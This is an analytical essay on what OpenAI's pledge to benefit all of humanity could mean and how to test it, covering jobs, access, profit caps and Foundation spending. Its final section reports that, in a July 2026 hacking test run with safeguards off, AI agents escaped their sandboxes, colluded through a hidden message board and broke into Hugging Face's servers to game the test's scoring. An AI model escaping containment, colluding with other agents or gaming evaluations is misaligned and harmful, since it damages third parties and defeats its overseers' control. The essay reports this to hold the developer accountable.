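The result depends on how much the forecaster takes into account. A typical ChatGPT user may have excellent prospects, while a user with epilepsy who asks how to stop her medication does not. If the forecaster has perfect foresight, the ex ante test gives the same result as the ex post test. If the forecaster ignores all differences between people, everyone has the same prospect, which is the average of all outcomes, and the test becomes one of net benefit. The economist John Harsanyi used this second approach in the 1950s to argue for maximizing average welfare.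 A reasonable standard falls between these extremes and considers what the developer knew or could readily have found out, so the evidence to look for is its incident reports and internal forecasts.

The developer could compensate the bookkeeper by paying her $20,000 a year, and she would no longer be worse off as long as it actually paid. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test, under which a change is an improvement if the winners *could* compensate the losers and still be better off. This test requires only a net benefit, so a change could pass it and still leave the bookkeeper worse off.

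Finding one person who lost more because of the developer than they received in compensation would refute this defense. State benefits rarely cover the whole loss. According to Hyman and colleagues, California pays unemployed workers up to half their previous weekly earnings, capped at $450 a week, for up to 26 weeks. Someone who loses a $40,000 job and spends a year out of work would get $10,000 in benefits and still be $30,000 short. Young people who never got a job offer are even harder to compensate, because nobody knows who they are. No payment can compensate a person who died, though it can help their family.

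**A lifetime of effects.** A developer might argue that the bookkeeper may later gain more from cheaper services and new medicines than she lost in pay. This defense fails for someone who has died, and it is weak for a worker who loses a job at 63 and never finds another. It is more plausible for the young, but they have large losses to make up. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz found in 2012 that Canadian graduates who entered work in a recession earned about 9% less at first and took around ten years to catch up. If the gap closed steadily, they lost a total of about 45% of a year's pay, which they did not recover by catching up. A developer using this defense should say how it will add up the gains and by what date they will cover the losses. If people who were 22 to 25 in 2026 are still worse off in 2040, after counting what they gained from AI, the defense has failed.

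**Rivals would have built it anyway.** Losses are smaller when compared with a world in which rivals release the same AI, but they do not always disappear. The translator still loses the extra pay she would have earned in the months before a rival's release, and a developer that wants to count effects over a lifetime has to include that loss.

If rivals would have released an identical model on the same day, OpenAI's release left nobody worse off or better off, so the pledge fails the second condition, which requires that people be better off. A company that disclaims layoffs because they would have happened without it also cannot take credit for cures that would have happened without it.

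If any of three developers would have caused the same layoffs, each can truthfully say that its own absence would have saved no jobs. But the philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference alone. This suggests comparing the present with a world in which none of the three developers had built its model.

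The defense is weaker for deaths than for jobs, because whether a chatbot gives a dangerous answer depends on how its developer trained and safeguarded it. Investigators could send the same messages many times to rival models from the same month. If those models usually told the user to see a doctor, she would probably have been safer with them.

### Could anyone have meant it?

One objection to this reading is that every major technology leaves someone worse off. Cars kill pedestrians, and electric light put lamplighters out of work. If no inventor could keep such a promise, it is uncharitable to assume OpenAI made it.

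The objection is convincing against the ex post version without compensation. With a billion users, even a one-in-ten-million chance of serious net harm would leave about 100 people worse off. It is less convincing against the other versions. Vaccines injure a few people, but nearly everyone who receives a recommended one has better prospects with it than without. Since 1988 the United States has also compensated people injured by certain vaccines, using a fund financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Someone who promised that a vaccine program would benefit everyone could reasonably mean that each person would have good odds and that the unlucky would be paid. OpenAI could mean the same, and its critics could then ask for forecasts of how people would fare and a fund to compensate those harmed.

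### The retreat to net benefit

The other response is to drop "all" and claim only net benefit, meaning that the sum of Wᵢ(A) − Wᵢ(B) over all people is positive. A developer that answers a bereaved family by citing how many people its product helps is already making this weaker promise.

Identifiable victims can hardly refute a claim that AI's total benefits exceed its total harms. US regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. If a billion users each gain $10 a year from a chatbot, the total gain is $10 billion, which would offset about 770 deaths a year at that value. A fall in labor's share of income would not refute the claim either, because the total doesn't depend on who receives the money.

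The job studies neither refute nor establish net benefit. They show no economy-wide displacement, but the Danish result that rules out an average loss of earnings above 2% also rules out an average gain above 2%. Pay does not capture what users gain from better health advice or easier work, however. A lasting fall in employment and living standards would count against the claim of net benefit if it was worst where people used AI most and no recession explained it.

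The claim of net benefit is easier to refute when judged by the effects expected at the time of release. Suppose a release would give each of eight billion people a benefit worth $100, or $800 billion in total, but the developer's own staff estimated a one in 1,000 chance that it would kill 1% of humanity. The expected loss is 80,000 lives, or $1.04 trillion at $13 million per life. If the staff's estimate was sound, it would refute the claim on the day of release, even if the catastrophe never happened.

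## If the pledge means a minimum for everyone

If the pledge means a minimum for everyone, the translator whose pay fell from $40,000 to $30,000 has no complaint as long as $30,000 is above that minimum. Someone whose life improved a little may have a complaint if they are still below it.

### Three blanks to fill

A pledge of this kind promises that by date T, every person will have at least an amount m of some good, such as access to AI, income, health or basic rights. The developer keeps the pledge if Gᵢ(T) ≥ m for every person *i*, where Gᵢ(T) is how much of the good that person has at date T.

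No observation can contradict the pledge if it leaves out the date, the threshold or the good being promised. Without a date, the developer can always say that it will make up a shortfall later. Without a threshold, it can count a village as having access to AI even if the residents share one phone and send a chatbot one question a week. If the developer has not named the good, it can wait until the date arrives and report whichever figure has improved most.

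The UN's Broadband Commission specified all three when it set a target that by 2025 a basic data plan in developing countries should cost less than 2% of average income. The ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, found that the median price in the least developed countries was still 6.1%, so those countries missed the target (ITU, 2026). Even this target does not quite set a minimum for everyone, because a group of countries can meet it at the median while many of its members do not, and 2% of a country's average income is a much larger share of a poor person's income.

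### Pushing people down and failing to lift them

Suppose the minimum is an income of $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. A call-center worker earning $10 a day loses his job to AI and ends up on $2. A farmer lived on $2 a day before AI and still does. Both are below the minimum, but the developer caused the worker's poverty and only failed to end the farmer's.

For the worker, critics would have to show that the developer's AI caused his loss, and they would face the same difficulties as the job studies. Nobody thinks AI made the farmer poor, so in his case critics would have to show that the developer had promised to help him and could have done so.

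Companies ordinarily have much weaker duties to people like the farmer. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should avoid infringing people's rights and address harm they are involved in. States are responsible for protecting people more generally. A company may choose to do more, but this does not offset the harm it does.

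But a promise can create a new duty. A stranger doesn't have to pay your rent unless he promised to. OpenAI pledged to "ensure" a benefit to "all of humanity", which includes the farmer. Anthropic and Google DeepMind described an aim and did not write "all", so it is harder to argue that they owe him anything.

How much OpenAI owes someone below the minimum depends on what it can control. It seems most reasonable to hold OpenAI responsible for its own conduct and to expect its best efforts on the rest. It would then break the pledge if it pushed someone below the minimum without a good excuse, or if it did not seriously try to lift someone who was already below it. The second standard has to be looser because OpenAI could not, for example, guarantee everyone a minimum income. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. If they fall short by $1 a day on average, closing the gap would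 cost about $290 billion a year, far more than OpenAI could pay. Access to AI is a fairer test because OpenAI makes the product and decides who may use it.

### Who can use AI now

The number of people below a minimum level of access depends heavily on where the minimum is set. ITU estimates that 2 billion people are offline. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* says nearly four billion lack the basics needed to use AI, which include electricity and computing as well as a connection. If the minimum is using AI, most of the world falls short. According to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site that reported Microsoft's latest figures, 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. The share was 28.8% in the richer countries of the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South.

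Use is a poor measure of access, though. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put use at 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, 5.7% in Cambodia and only 31.3% in the United States, even though most of the Americans who did not use AI could have. The estimates are also rough. Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, extrapolates from activity on its own products, and it lists 7.6% for eight countries from Ethiopia to South Sudan, which suggests it used one estimate for the region. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) says the estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

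The gap in use between North and South has grown from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6. A minimum for everyone allows any amount of inequality above it, so the wider gap is not a breach. The relevant figure is use in the South, which rose from 13.1% to 16.2%. OpenAI also reports that it is growing fastest in lower- and middle-income countries, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

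If some people don't receive the minimum, whether OpenAI has broken its pledge or just hasn't finished fulfilling it depends on what is preventing them from receiving it. OpenAI has much more control over some obstacles than others.

An AI developer has the least control over whether people can get online. In low-income countries 32% of people use the internet, compared with 93% in high-income countries. Missing networks explain little of the global shortfall. About 97% of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G signal, so at least seven in eight of those offline do too. Many have no phone (in low-income countries, only 57% of people aged 10 and over own one), cannot afford data or lack the skills to use it. An AI company did not cause this and cannot fix it alone, so the 2 billion people still offline are evidence of an unfinished job rather than a broken pledge. The number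 offline fell by about 100 million in the past year, and at that pace it would take 20 years to reach zero, which gives an indication of a realistic date for reaching everyone.

OpenAI can do more about language, because it chooses what to train its models on and which languages to test. Microsoft found that, after adjusting for income and internet access, people use AI less in countries where "low-resource" languages dominate, such as Malawi and Laos. These languages have little digital text to train on. Gains in Japanese suggest how much a developer can change. On a standard test of general knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 20 points lower in Japanese than in English. On a harder test, GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English. The share of Japanese people using AI also rose from 16.7% to 22.5% in under a year, though the models' better Japanese may not have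 caused all of that increase.

The multilingual version of the general-knowledge test covers 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba but not Lao or Malawi's Chichewa. Poor answers in Lao today reflect unfinished work, but they would become evidence of a breach if OpenAI had the data and money to improve them and stopped trying because Laos is a small market.

In a country where the average income is $1,000 a year, one month of ChatGPT Plus at the American price of $20 would take 2% of a year's income. People there have to rely on the free version, and OpenAI decides how capable it is and how much anyone may use it. In November 2025 the company began offering people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, a cheaper paid plan, but such an offer raises people above the minimum only while it lasts. If OpenAI withdrew the free version from poor countries, it would push people below a level they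 had already reached, and it could not blame governments or a lack of electricity. Its best excuse would be that it could no longer afford to provide the free version, which outsiders could check against its accounts and other spending.

**Excluded countries.** OpenAI has the most direct control over where it offers its service. In about May 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* omitted eight members of the United Nations: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela. About 1.7 billion people, a fifth of humanity, live in these countries. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that the company may block or suspend accounts used from such places. A student who opens an account in Kazakhstan and moves home to Russia could lose access because of OpenAI's own decision.

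Leaving a country off its list does not by itself mean OpenAI broke the pledge. American sanctions limit what US companies may sell in some of the omitted countries, and China's government blocks ChatGPT. OpenAI would be in breach if it could serve a country lawfully and safely but stayed out because the revenue was too small. OpenAI does not explain the omissions, so outsiders cannot tell legal barriers from business choices. Publishing a reason for each omission would settle much of the question.

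Whether people in China have the minimum also depends on how it is defined. If it means access to capable AI from any company, most of them may already have it, because Chinese companies offer chatbots. Microsoft estimated that 16.4% of working-age people there used generative AI in early 2026, close to the world average. But nearly everyone in China is below the minimum if it means access to OpenAI's models.

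### What OpenAI has said about reaching everyone

*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) comes closer to setting a minimum than the Charter does. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, list three main goals for the company, one of which is to "Give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". This goal names a specific good and includes everyone. The only threshold they give is that people should be able to use AI "as much as they need", which no company could supply without deciding what people need. They set no date for this goal. They do give a date for another, writing that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, so the company can evidently set itself a date even for something very hard to predict.

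Their main analogy is the arrival of electricity in rural America in the 1920s, though they acknowledge that its benefits spread unevenly. In the mid-1930s about nine in ten American farms still had no power, largely because private utilities thought the lines would be unprofitable. Most farms got electricity only after the federal government began lending money to build lines in 1935. By Microsoft's figures, 11% of people in the Global South still have none. The analogy supports the hope that a useful technology will spread, but it also suggests that private suppliers may not serve places where they can't make a profit, and that "eventually" can take more than a century.

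OpenAI had already heard a similar warning from its own advisers. In April 2025 it convened a group of civic leaders, including the labor organizer Dolores Huerta, to recommend how its nonprofit should use its resources. The Commission to Advise OpenAI’s Nonprofit (2025) reported that people were enthusiastic about the mission but wondered how it would work "in a world where “all” too often ends up meaning “some”".

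The Commission's consultation illustrated the difficulty. Over three months it heard from more than 500 people and 100 organizations, which it said represented over 7 million Americans. That is less than 0.1% of the world's population, all in one rich country. The members acknowledged that AI is a global force and said they had started where their roots were deepest. That is a sensible way to start advising a charity, but the Commission could not learn from it what minimum a farmer in Malawi would want.

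The Commission recommended that the nonprofit regularly publish "evidence-based assessments" of how well it is achieving its mission. If the mission means a minimum for everyone, nobody could write such an assessment without first choosing a good, a threshold and a date. In its reply, OpenAI's board thanked the members and promised to keep listening, but adopted none of their specific recommendations.

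### When access brings no benefit

The Commission also argued that fairness means more than access to tools. This suggests an objection to the whole test, because OpenAI pledged that AGI would *benefit* everyone, and a person can have access to a tool without benefiting from it.

Esther, a hypothetical farmer, grows maize in Malawi and lives on $600 a year. She has a phone and can use ChatGPT for free. When her plants turn yellow, she describes them in Chichewa, and ChatGPT correctly tells her that the soil lacks nitrogen and names the right fertilizer. The fertilizer costs $60 and would add $150 to the value of her harvest. But she has no savings and nobody will lend to her, so she harvests the same amount as last year and has spent $5 on mobile data.

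If the pledge means a minimum level of access, OpenAI has met it for Esther, and the answer she got was as good as anyone could ask for. But she is $5 worse off. If the minimum is instead $3 a day, or $1,095 a year, she was $495 short before she had ChatGPT and is $500 short now.

Now suppose a lender offers her the $60 for $12 in interest. She ends the year $73 better off ($150 − $60 − $12 − $5) with the same access. The advice was worthless without the loan, which might itself have been worthless without the advice. The economist Amartya Sen similarly observed that a bicycle gives mobility only to people who can ride it. Countries also differ sharply in how well they turn AI into productivity, jobs and public services, and the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* attributes these differences to weaknesses in areas such as electricity, skills and institutions.

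OpenAI could reply that it offers an opportunity and lets people decide what to do with it. Altman and Pachocki write about empowering people to benefit "in whatever way they choose". That is a good answer in the case of someone who has ChatGPT and prefers not to use it, but a poor one in the case of Esther, who made a choice she could not afford to act on.

Access is therefore a proxy target, like installing the X-ray model on computers that nobody switches on. OpenAI could give all eight billion people access and still not have benefited everyone. People can also benefit without access. A man who has never been online may live ten years longer because researchers used AI to develop a malaria drug. He would meet a minimum for health but not one for access. So a critic who cites the 2 billion people offline has shown that they lack the tool, but must still show that AI has not helped them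 in some other way.

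## If the pledge means a fair share of the gains

If the pledge means a fair share of the gains, critics need a formula for who should get how much before they can show that a developer broke it. OpenAI's Charter does not include one.

### What "broadly distributed" could require

The most demanding formula is that all eight billion people gain the same amount. That has already not happened, because an OpenAI employee who owns shares has gained far more than a farmer in Malawi. Equal shares would also be small. Not For Private Gain (2026) put the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI Group at close to $200 billion in September. Divided equally, that would be a single payment of about $25 per person. A looser version requires only that AI raise everyone's income by the same percentage. The pledge would be broken under this version if AI raised one group's share of total income.

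Another formula follows Parfit's argument that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A simple version weights each dollar in inverse proportion to the recipient's income, so $1 for someone living on $600 a year counts as much as $100 for someone living on $60,000. Suppose a developer's AI brings the richer person $2,000 a year and the poorer person $5. After weighting, the poorer person's gain counts as $500, still only a quarter of the richer person's. That would be evidence against the developer if it could have done more for the poor at a similar cost.

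The last formula caps what insiders (investors and employees) may keep, regardless of who gets the rest. OpenAI used to have such a cap. If any insider receives more than the cap, the developer has broken the pledge. This is the easiest of the three formulas to check, because the evidence is in the company's own accounts and nobody has to measure everyone's welfare.

### The profit cap and what replaced it

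In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to raise more money than it could expect from donors. The subsidiary capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors. Everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit's own expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to Beaty (2026) in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*. Its main claim on OpenAI's future was now the money above the caps, which would exist only if the company became enormously profitable. OpenAI still promoted the caps as an important part of its charitable mission, as Not For Private Gain noted, because they reserved any outsized profits from AGI for humanity. The caps may have been looser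 than they sounded. According to press reports in 2023, OpenAI planned to raise them by 20% a year from 2025, which would turn a 100-fold limit into a 619-fold limit within a decade.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would remove the caps. Altman told employees in a letter that a capped structure had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. He wrote that OpenAI would move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

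The nonprofit's proposed stake changed during the negotiations. Press reports in January 2025 suggested about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculated as 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. By October, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware had finished reviewing the deal, the stake was 26%, valued at about $130 billion. The nonprofit had previously held about 2% of the equity, according to a 2023 report, and had a right to all profits above the caps.

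It also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. That would take average growth of 16.6% a year. OpenAI has not published how many shares the warrant covers.

If the pledge included a cap on insiders' returns, OpenAI openly abandoned that part of it in 2025. But the Charter has never mentioned a cap, so OpenAI can argue that it only replaced one way of sharing the gains with another. That argument is more convincing if the new way gives the public at least as much as the old one did.

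### When the old rule was better

Let V be the value of the company and C the most that all the capped investors and employees could claim together. In a simple model, the nonprofit gets:

- under the old rule, V − C if V is greater than C, and otherwise nothing
- under the new rule, 0.26V

The old rule is better for the nonprofit whenever the company's value, V, is more than about 1.35 times the capped claims, C. The two are equal when V − C = 0.26V, or V = C/0.74.

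OpenAI has not disclosed C. With an invented C of $740 billion, the rules are equal when the company is worth $1 trillion:

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's share, old rule | Nonprofit's share, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $260 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.26 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.26 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

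The new rule gives the nonprofit more than the old one if OpenAI is moderately successful, and much less if it is spectacularly successful. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the company ends up worth $500 billion and a 10% chance that it ends up worth $10 trillion. The new rule gives the nonprofit more in the likelier case, but its expected share is only $377 billion, compared with $926 billion under the old rule. The old rule's average is higher because it gives the nonprofit $9.26 trillion if the company is worth $10 trillion. A pledge about AGI is largely about that less likely case. If AGI arrives and one company captures much of the world's new wealth, the old rule would have sent most of the company's value to a charity.

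The model leaves out the nonprofit's former 2% of the equity and the chance that the company, while still worth less than C, would later be worth more. Both made the old arrangement more valuable than the table shows. The model also holds C and the 26% fixed, but C would have grown as OpenAI took on new capped investors, and the 26% shrinks whenever OpenAI sells new shares to others.

Most importantly, this calculation ignores that V may depend on the rule. According to OpenAI's account of an October 2025 discussion with two of its executives, the new structure gives the for-profit enough capital to build the computing power it needs. If investors would have refused to fund a capped company, and it had stalled at $500 billion, the nonprofit would have been better off with 26% of a larger company. But if a capped OpenAI would have reached $2 trillion, the uncapped one must reach about $4.8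 trillion before the nonprofit gets as much.

The warrant narrows the gap by an unknown amount. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation had equity worth about $140.2 billion and share rights worth $26.8 billion at the end of 2025. If those rights are the warrant, it must cover at least 19% as many shares as the Foundation already holds, or about 5% of the company, because a right to shares that may never arrive cannot be worth more than the shares. It could cover many more. To match the old rule at the table's $5 trillion valuation, it would have to raise the Foundation's stake from 26% to about 85%.

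Not For Private Gain would accept the exchange if the stake and warrant together were worth about as much as the old rights, judged by the financial projections OpenAI showed its investors. Otherwise, the group considers it a loss for the public. The group also worries that the warrant's deadline gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed when caution would be better. Publishing the old caps, those projections and the warrant's terms would let outsiders make the comparison properly. Until then, they can reasonably say that the public gave up most of its claim on an extreme success, but not whether the exchange was bad overall.

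### A promise with the numbers filled in

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, working with the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, proposed a pledge that would be much easier to check. Under their Windfall Clause, an AI company commits in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. The amount depends on the company's profits as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. As with income tax, the company pays a higher rate on each higher band of profit.

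For example, suppose the clause requires nothing on profits up to 1% of world output and 20% on anything above that (both rates are invented). With world output of roughly $120 trillion, the threshold is $1.2 trillion. A company that made a profit of $2 trillion in a year would owe 20% of $800 billion, or $160 billion. If its accounts showed that profit and the recipients got $50 billion, the company would have broken its pledge, however "benefit" is defined.

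O'Keefe and colleagues argued that American corporate law would permit companies to sign, and that they might do so because such profits are unlikely, which makes the expected cost low at the time of signing. The best time to ask is before anyone knows which company will win, since the winner would have hundreds of billions of dollars to lose by agreeing afterward.

A company could reduce what it owes under the clause by spending heavily on data centers to keep its reported profits low, or by earning profits through an affiliate that never signed, so the contract would need to define profit carefully. The clause also requires nothing from a company whose profits are large but still a small share of world output. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in November 2026, according to EconoTimes, or 0.04% of world output. Even if all of that were profit, OpenAI would owe nothing under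 the invented rates.

A promise can be checkable without being generous. If OpenAI earned $2 trillion and paid it all out as dividends, the Foundation would receive $520 billion from a 26% stake, more than three times what the example clause requires. The clause is still a better pledge because outsiders could tell whether the company had kept it.

### What the Foundation has done with its share

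A charity's stake in a company benefits people only when the charity spends it. OpenAI's nonprofit granted $7.6 million in 2024, according to Beaty. In 2025 it granted about $41 million to more than 200 organizations, EconoTimes reported. That was about $1 for every $4,000 of its interests in OpenAI at the end of that year. Most of the money came in one December round, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) described as OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment to date.

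The planned increase is large. In March, Taylor (2026) wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in medical research, jobs, AI resilience (preparing society for AI's risks) and community programs. In August, the OpenAI Foundation reported that it was well on its way. Because the plan has an amount and a date, the Foundation's accounts should show by about the end of March 2027 whether it met the goal. By contrast, OpenAI gave no timetable for the $25 billion it committed in October 2025 to curing diseases and AI resilience, which would take 25 years to spend at $1 billion a year.

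Not For Private Gain objected that $1 billion is less than 1% of the Foundation's stake. American law requires private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. On a stake of $200 billion, that would be $10 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so it can legally spend less, but the rule is a useful guide to what lawmakers consider reasonable for a charity funded by a large fortune.

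OpenAI argues in part that its nonprofit can now start spending before AGI arrives. Under the cap, it would have had to wait for profits that might never come. Taylor argued in 2025 that the Foundation's stake grows with the company, so commercial success pays for more philanthropy. The Foundation is also new to giving at this scale. In August it described its team as "still small" and was hiring for more than 20 roles. Going from $41 million to $1 billion in grants is a 24-fold increase. Going straight to $10 billion would have been a 244-fold increase and would clearly have risked waste. To spend $10 billion a year, the Foundation would also have to sell or borrow against shares in a company that is not yet publicly traded.

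Waiting for its shares to grow is a weak reason for a charity to delay spending when its own company expects AGI soon. At 15% a year, $10 billion in shares would become $20 billion in five years. But Not For Private Gain pointed out that Altman expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, the years when help with lost jobs and new biological threats would matter most are close, and money that doubles by 2031 may arrive too late. A slow first year is understandable. The case against the Foundation would be much stronger if it were still spending 0.5% of its assets in 2029, with a full staff and shares it could easily sell.

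Who receives the money matters as well as how much there is. In October 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) named 163 nonprofits that would share $50 million. All are in the United States, as were the 208 that received grants in December 2025. Someone who thinks "broadly" means priority to the worst off would find that hard to defend if it were typical of the Foundation's spending. It may not be typical, since the community grants are a small part of the $1 billion, and in September the Foundation published plans on AI forecasting for smallholder farmers. A breakdown of spending by the recipients' country and income would show whether it is.

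The new grants also avoid one conflict of interest. Not For Private Gain had warned that the Foundation might pay to train people to use ChatGPT, which would bring customers to OpenAI. The grantees can choose any AI tool or none.

The Foundation could also lose part of its share by paying for things that OpenAI Group would otherwise have paid for. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain noted that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing through their for-profit businesses. If OpenAI Group contributed $100 million, the Foundation would bear $26 million of the cost through its 26% stake, and the other shareholders would bear $74 million. If the Foundation paid instead, it would bear the full $100 million. When the company would have paid anyway, the Foundation's payment saves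 the other shareholders $74 million.

A much larger sum may depend on the same question. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. If OpenAI Group issued new shares for this, every shareholder's stake would shrink, and the Foundation's would fall from 26% to 24.7%. If the Foundation gave up its own shares instead, its stake would fall to 21% and the other shareholders' stakes would not change. The difference to the Foundation is nearly $30 billion at September's valuation. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI has not clarified which it intends.

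The Foundation's grants, however good, can't show whether OpenAI shares its gains fairly, because most of what OpenAI produces never passes through the Foundation. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor who studies nonprofits, told Beaty that people focus on the money, but that it matters just as much whether the product serves humanity as its founders envisioned. A free answer that saves someone a $200 legal fee is also a share of the gains, but it doesn't appear on a tax form.

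### Labor's share of income

Most people get most of their income from work, so a fall in workers' share of national income is a natural warning sign. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that workers received about 63% of the output of nonfarm businesses in 2000, 57% in 2016 and 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947.

Workers' pay can rise even as their share of output falls. If a country's output grows from $100 to $130 while labor's share drops from 60% to 50%, workers' total pay rises from $60 to $65. Under the Pareto reading, workers may have no grounds for complaint. If "broadly distributed" means that everyone's income should grow by the same percentage, workers got $13 too little, because 60% of $130 is $78.

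But these figures are poor evidence against any AI developer. About two-thirds of the fall in labor's share between 2000 and 2025 had happened by 2016, six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Economists have attributed the earlier decline to foreign competition, weaker unions, older kinds of automation and the growth of dominant companies that need few workers for each dollar of sales. Any of these may still be lowering labor's share.

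OpenAI is also small compared with the American economy. US nonfarm businesses produce roughly $24 trillion a year, so one percentage point of labor's share is worth about $240 billion. If all of OpenAI's $50 billion in revenue had come out of American wages, which it plainly did not, it would have lowered labor's share by about 0.2 points. The indirect effect could be larger, since a company might pay OpenAI $1 million for software that lets it cut $10 million from its payroll. Most of the savings would go to that company's shareholders or, through lower prices, to its customers, and OpenAI has little control over which.

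Even if economists established that AI had lowered labor's share by one point, they would still have to divide the $240 billion among several developers. If OpenAI sold 30% of the AI that businesses used, they could assign it 30% of the effect, or $72 billion. But compared with a world in which rivals sold similar models instead, OpenAI's contribution is close to zero. Wage data can't show whether market share is the right way to allocate responsibility.

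A developer's own choices are better evidence, because its rivals did not make them. For example, if a developer promised to share the gains and then lobbied against a tax designed to share them, it would have to explain how it meant to keep its promise.

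## If the pledge sets limits on what the developer may do

A developer that promises good results can defend a harmful act by pointing to the good it does elsewhere, but a developer that promises never to do certain things cannot defend doing them that way. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits side constraints and distinguished them from goals. Someone whose goal is to reduce the number of broken promises in the world might break one to prevent five others, while someone who treats keeping promises as a side constraint will keep theirs whatever other people do.

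Suppose a developer can release a model now or in six months. Releasing it now would bring $100 billion in benefits, but would also help a few users do serious harm worth $30 billion. Waiting would bring $60 billion in benefits and no harm. A developer that considers only net benefit would release it now, because $70 billion is more than $60 billion. If it has promised not to enable serious harm, it has to wait, and the net benefit to the world is $10 billion smaller. In general, the developer must choose the act *a* with the highest net benefit B(a) among those outside F, the set of forbidden acts.

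One objection to such limits is that obeying a rule seems perverse when it leaves the world worse off. Nozick answered that people are separate individuals, and that nobody may use one of them as a resource for the rest. A company also has a practical reason to obey the rule, because managers who are allowed to make an exception whenever the benefits look large enough will probably judge them large enough whenever money is at stake.

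Nozick left open whether someone may violate a side constraint to avert a "catastrophic moral horror". That exception could excuse almost any breach by an AI developer who sincerely believes that a careless rival could kill everyone.

### The limits in OpenAI's Charter

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power, and to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI. It is easier to show that OpenAI broke promises like these than that it broke a promise about everyone's welfare, because one forbidden act is enough and nobody has to measure how everyone is doing. It also matters much less what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI can't excuse a forbidden act by saying that a rival would have done the same, just as a bank guard can't excuse a theft by saying that the next guard would have stolen too.

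It is hard to decide which acts the pledge forbids. A workable interpretation of "harm humanity" is that OpenAI must not cause or enable serious harm to many people, or take an unjustified risk of it. If the phrase meant only harm to the species as a whole, hardly anything short of a pandemic or a war would count, and the evidence would arrive too late to be useful. If it meant harm to any person, OpenAI would break its pledge whenever someone used ChatGPT to write a convincing scam email. Altman supports counting risk as well as actual harm, since in his 2026 principles he accepts a responsibility to prevent catastrophic harm and to err "on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty".

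The phrase "enabling uses" also suggests that the drafters were thinking of customers. But it would be strange for OpenAI to promise to stop its customers from attacking other people's computers but leave itself free to do so.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do at full strength, and ran them as agents (models that act on their own over many steps) inside isolated virtual computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the isolation, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

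OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. It found no effect on its own customers' data.

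The agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test, and no person ordered them to. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. The agents were worried about a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

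Whether OpenAI crossed a limit depends largely on what its staff knew beforehand. The dates below come from OpenAI's own two accounts.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Did not recognize the wider significance |
| June 27 | An alert, which they traced to agents in a hacking test using a message board | Advised that the test did not have to stop |
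| July 4–6 | A crashed internal service, and signs that agents had taken control of it | Took the service offline and closed the holes they had found |
| July 7 | No new warning | Resumed the hacking tests |
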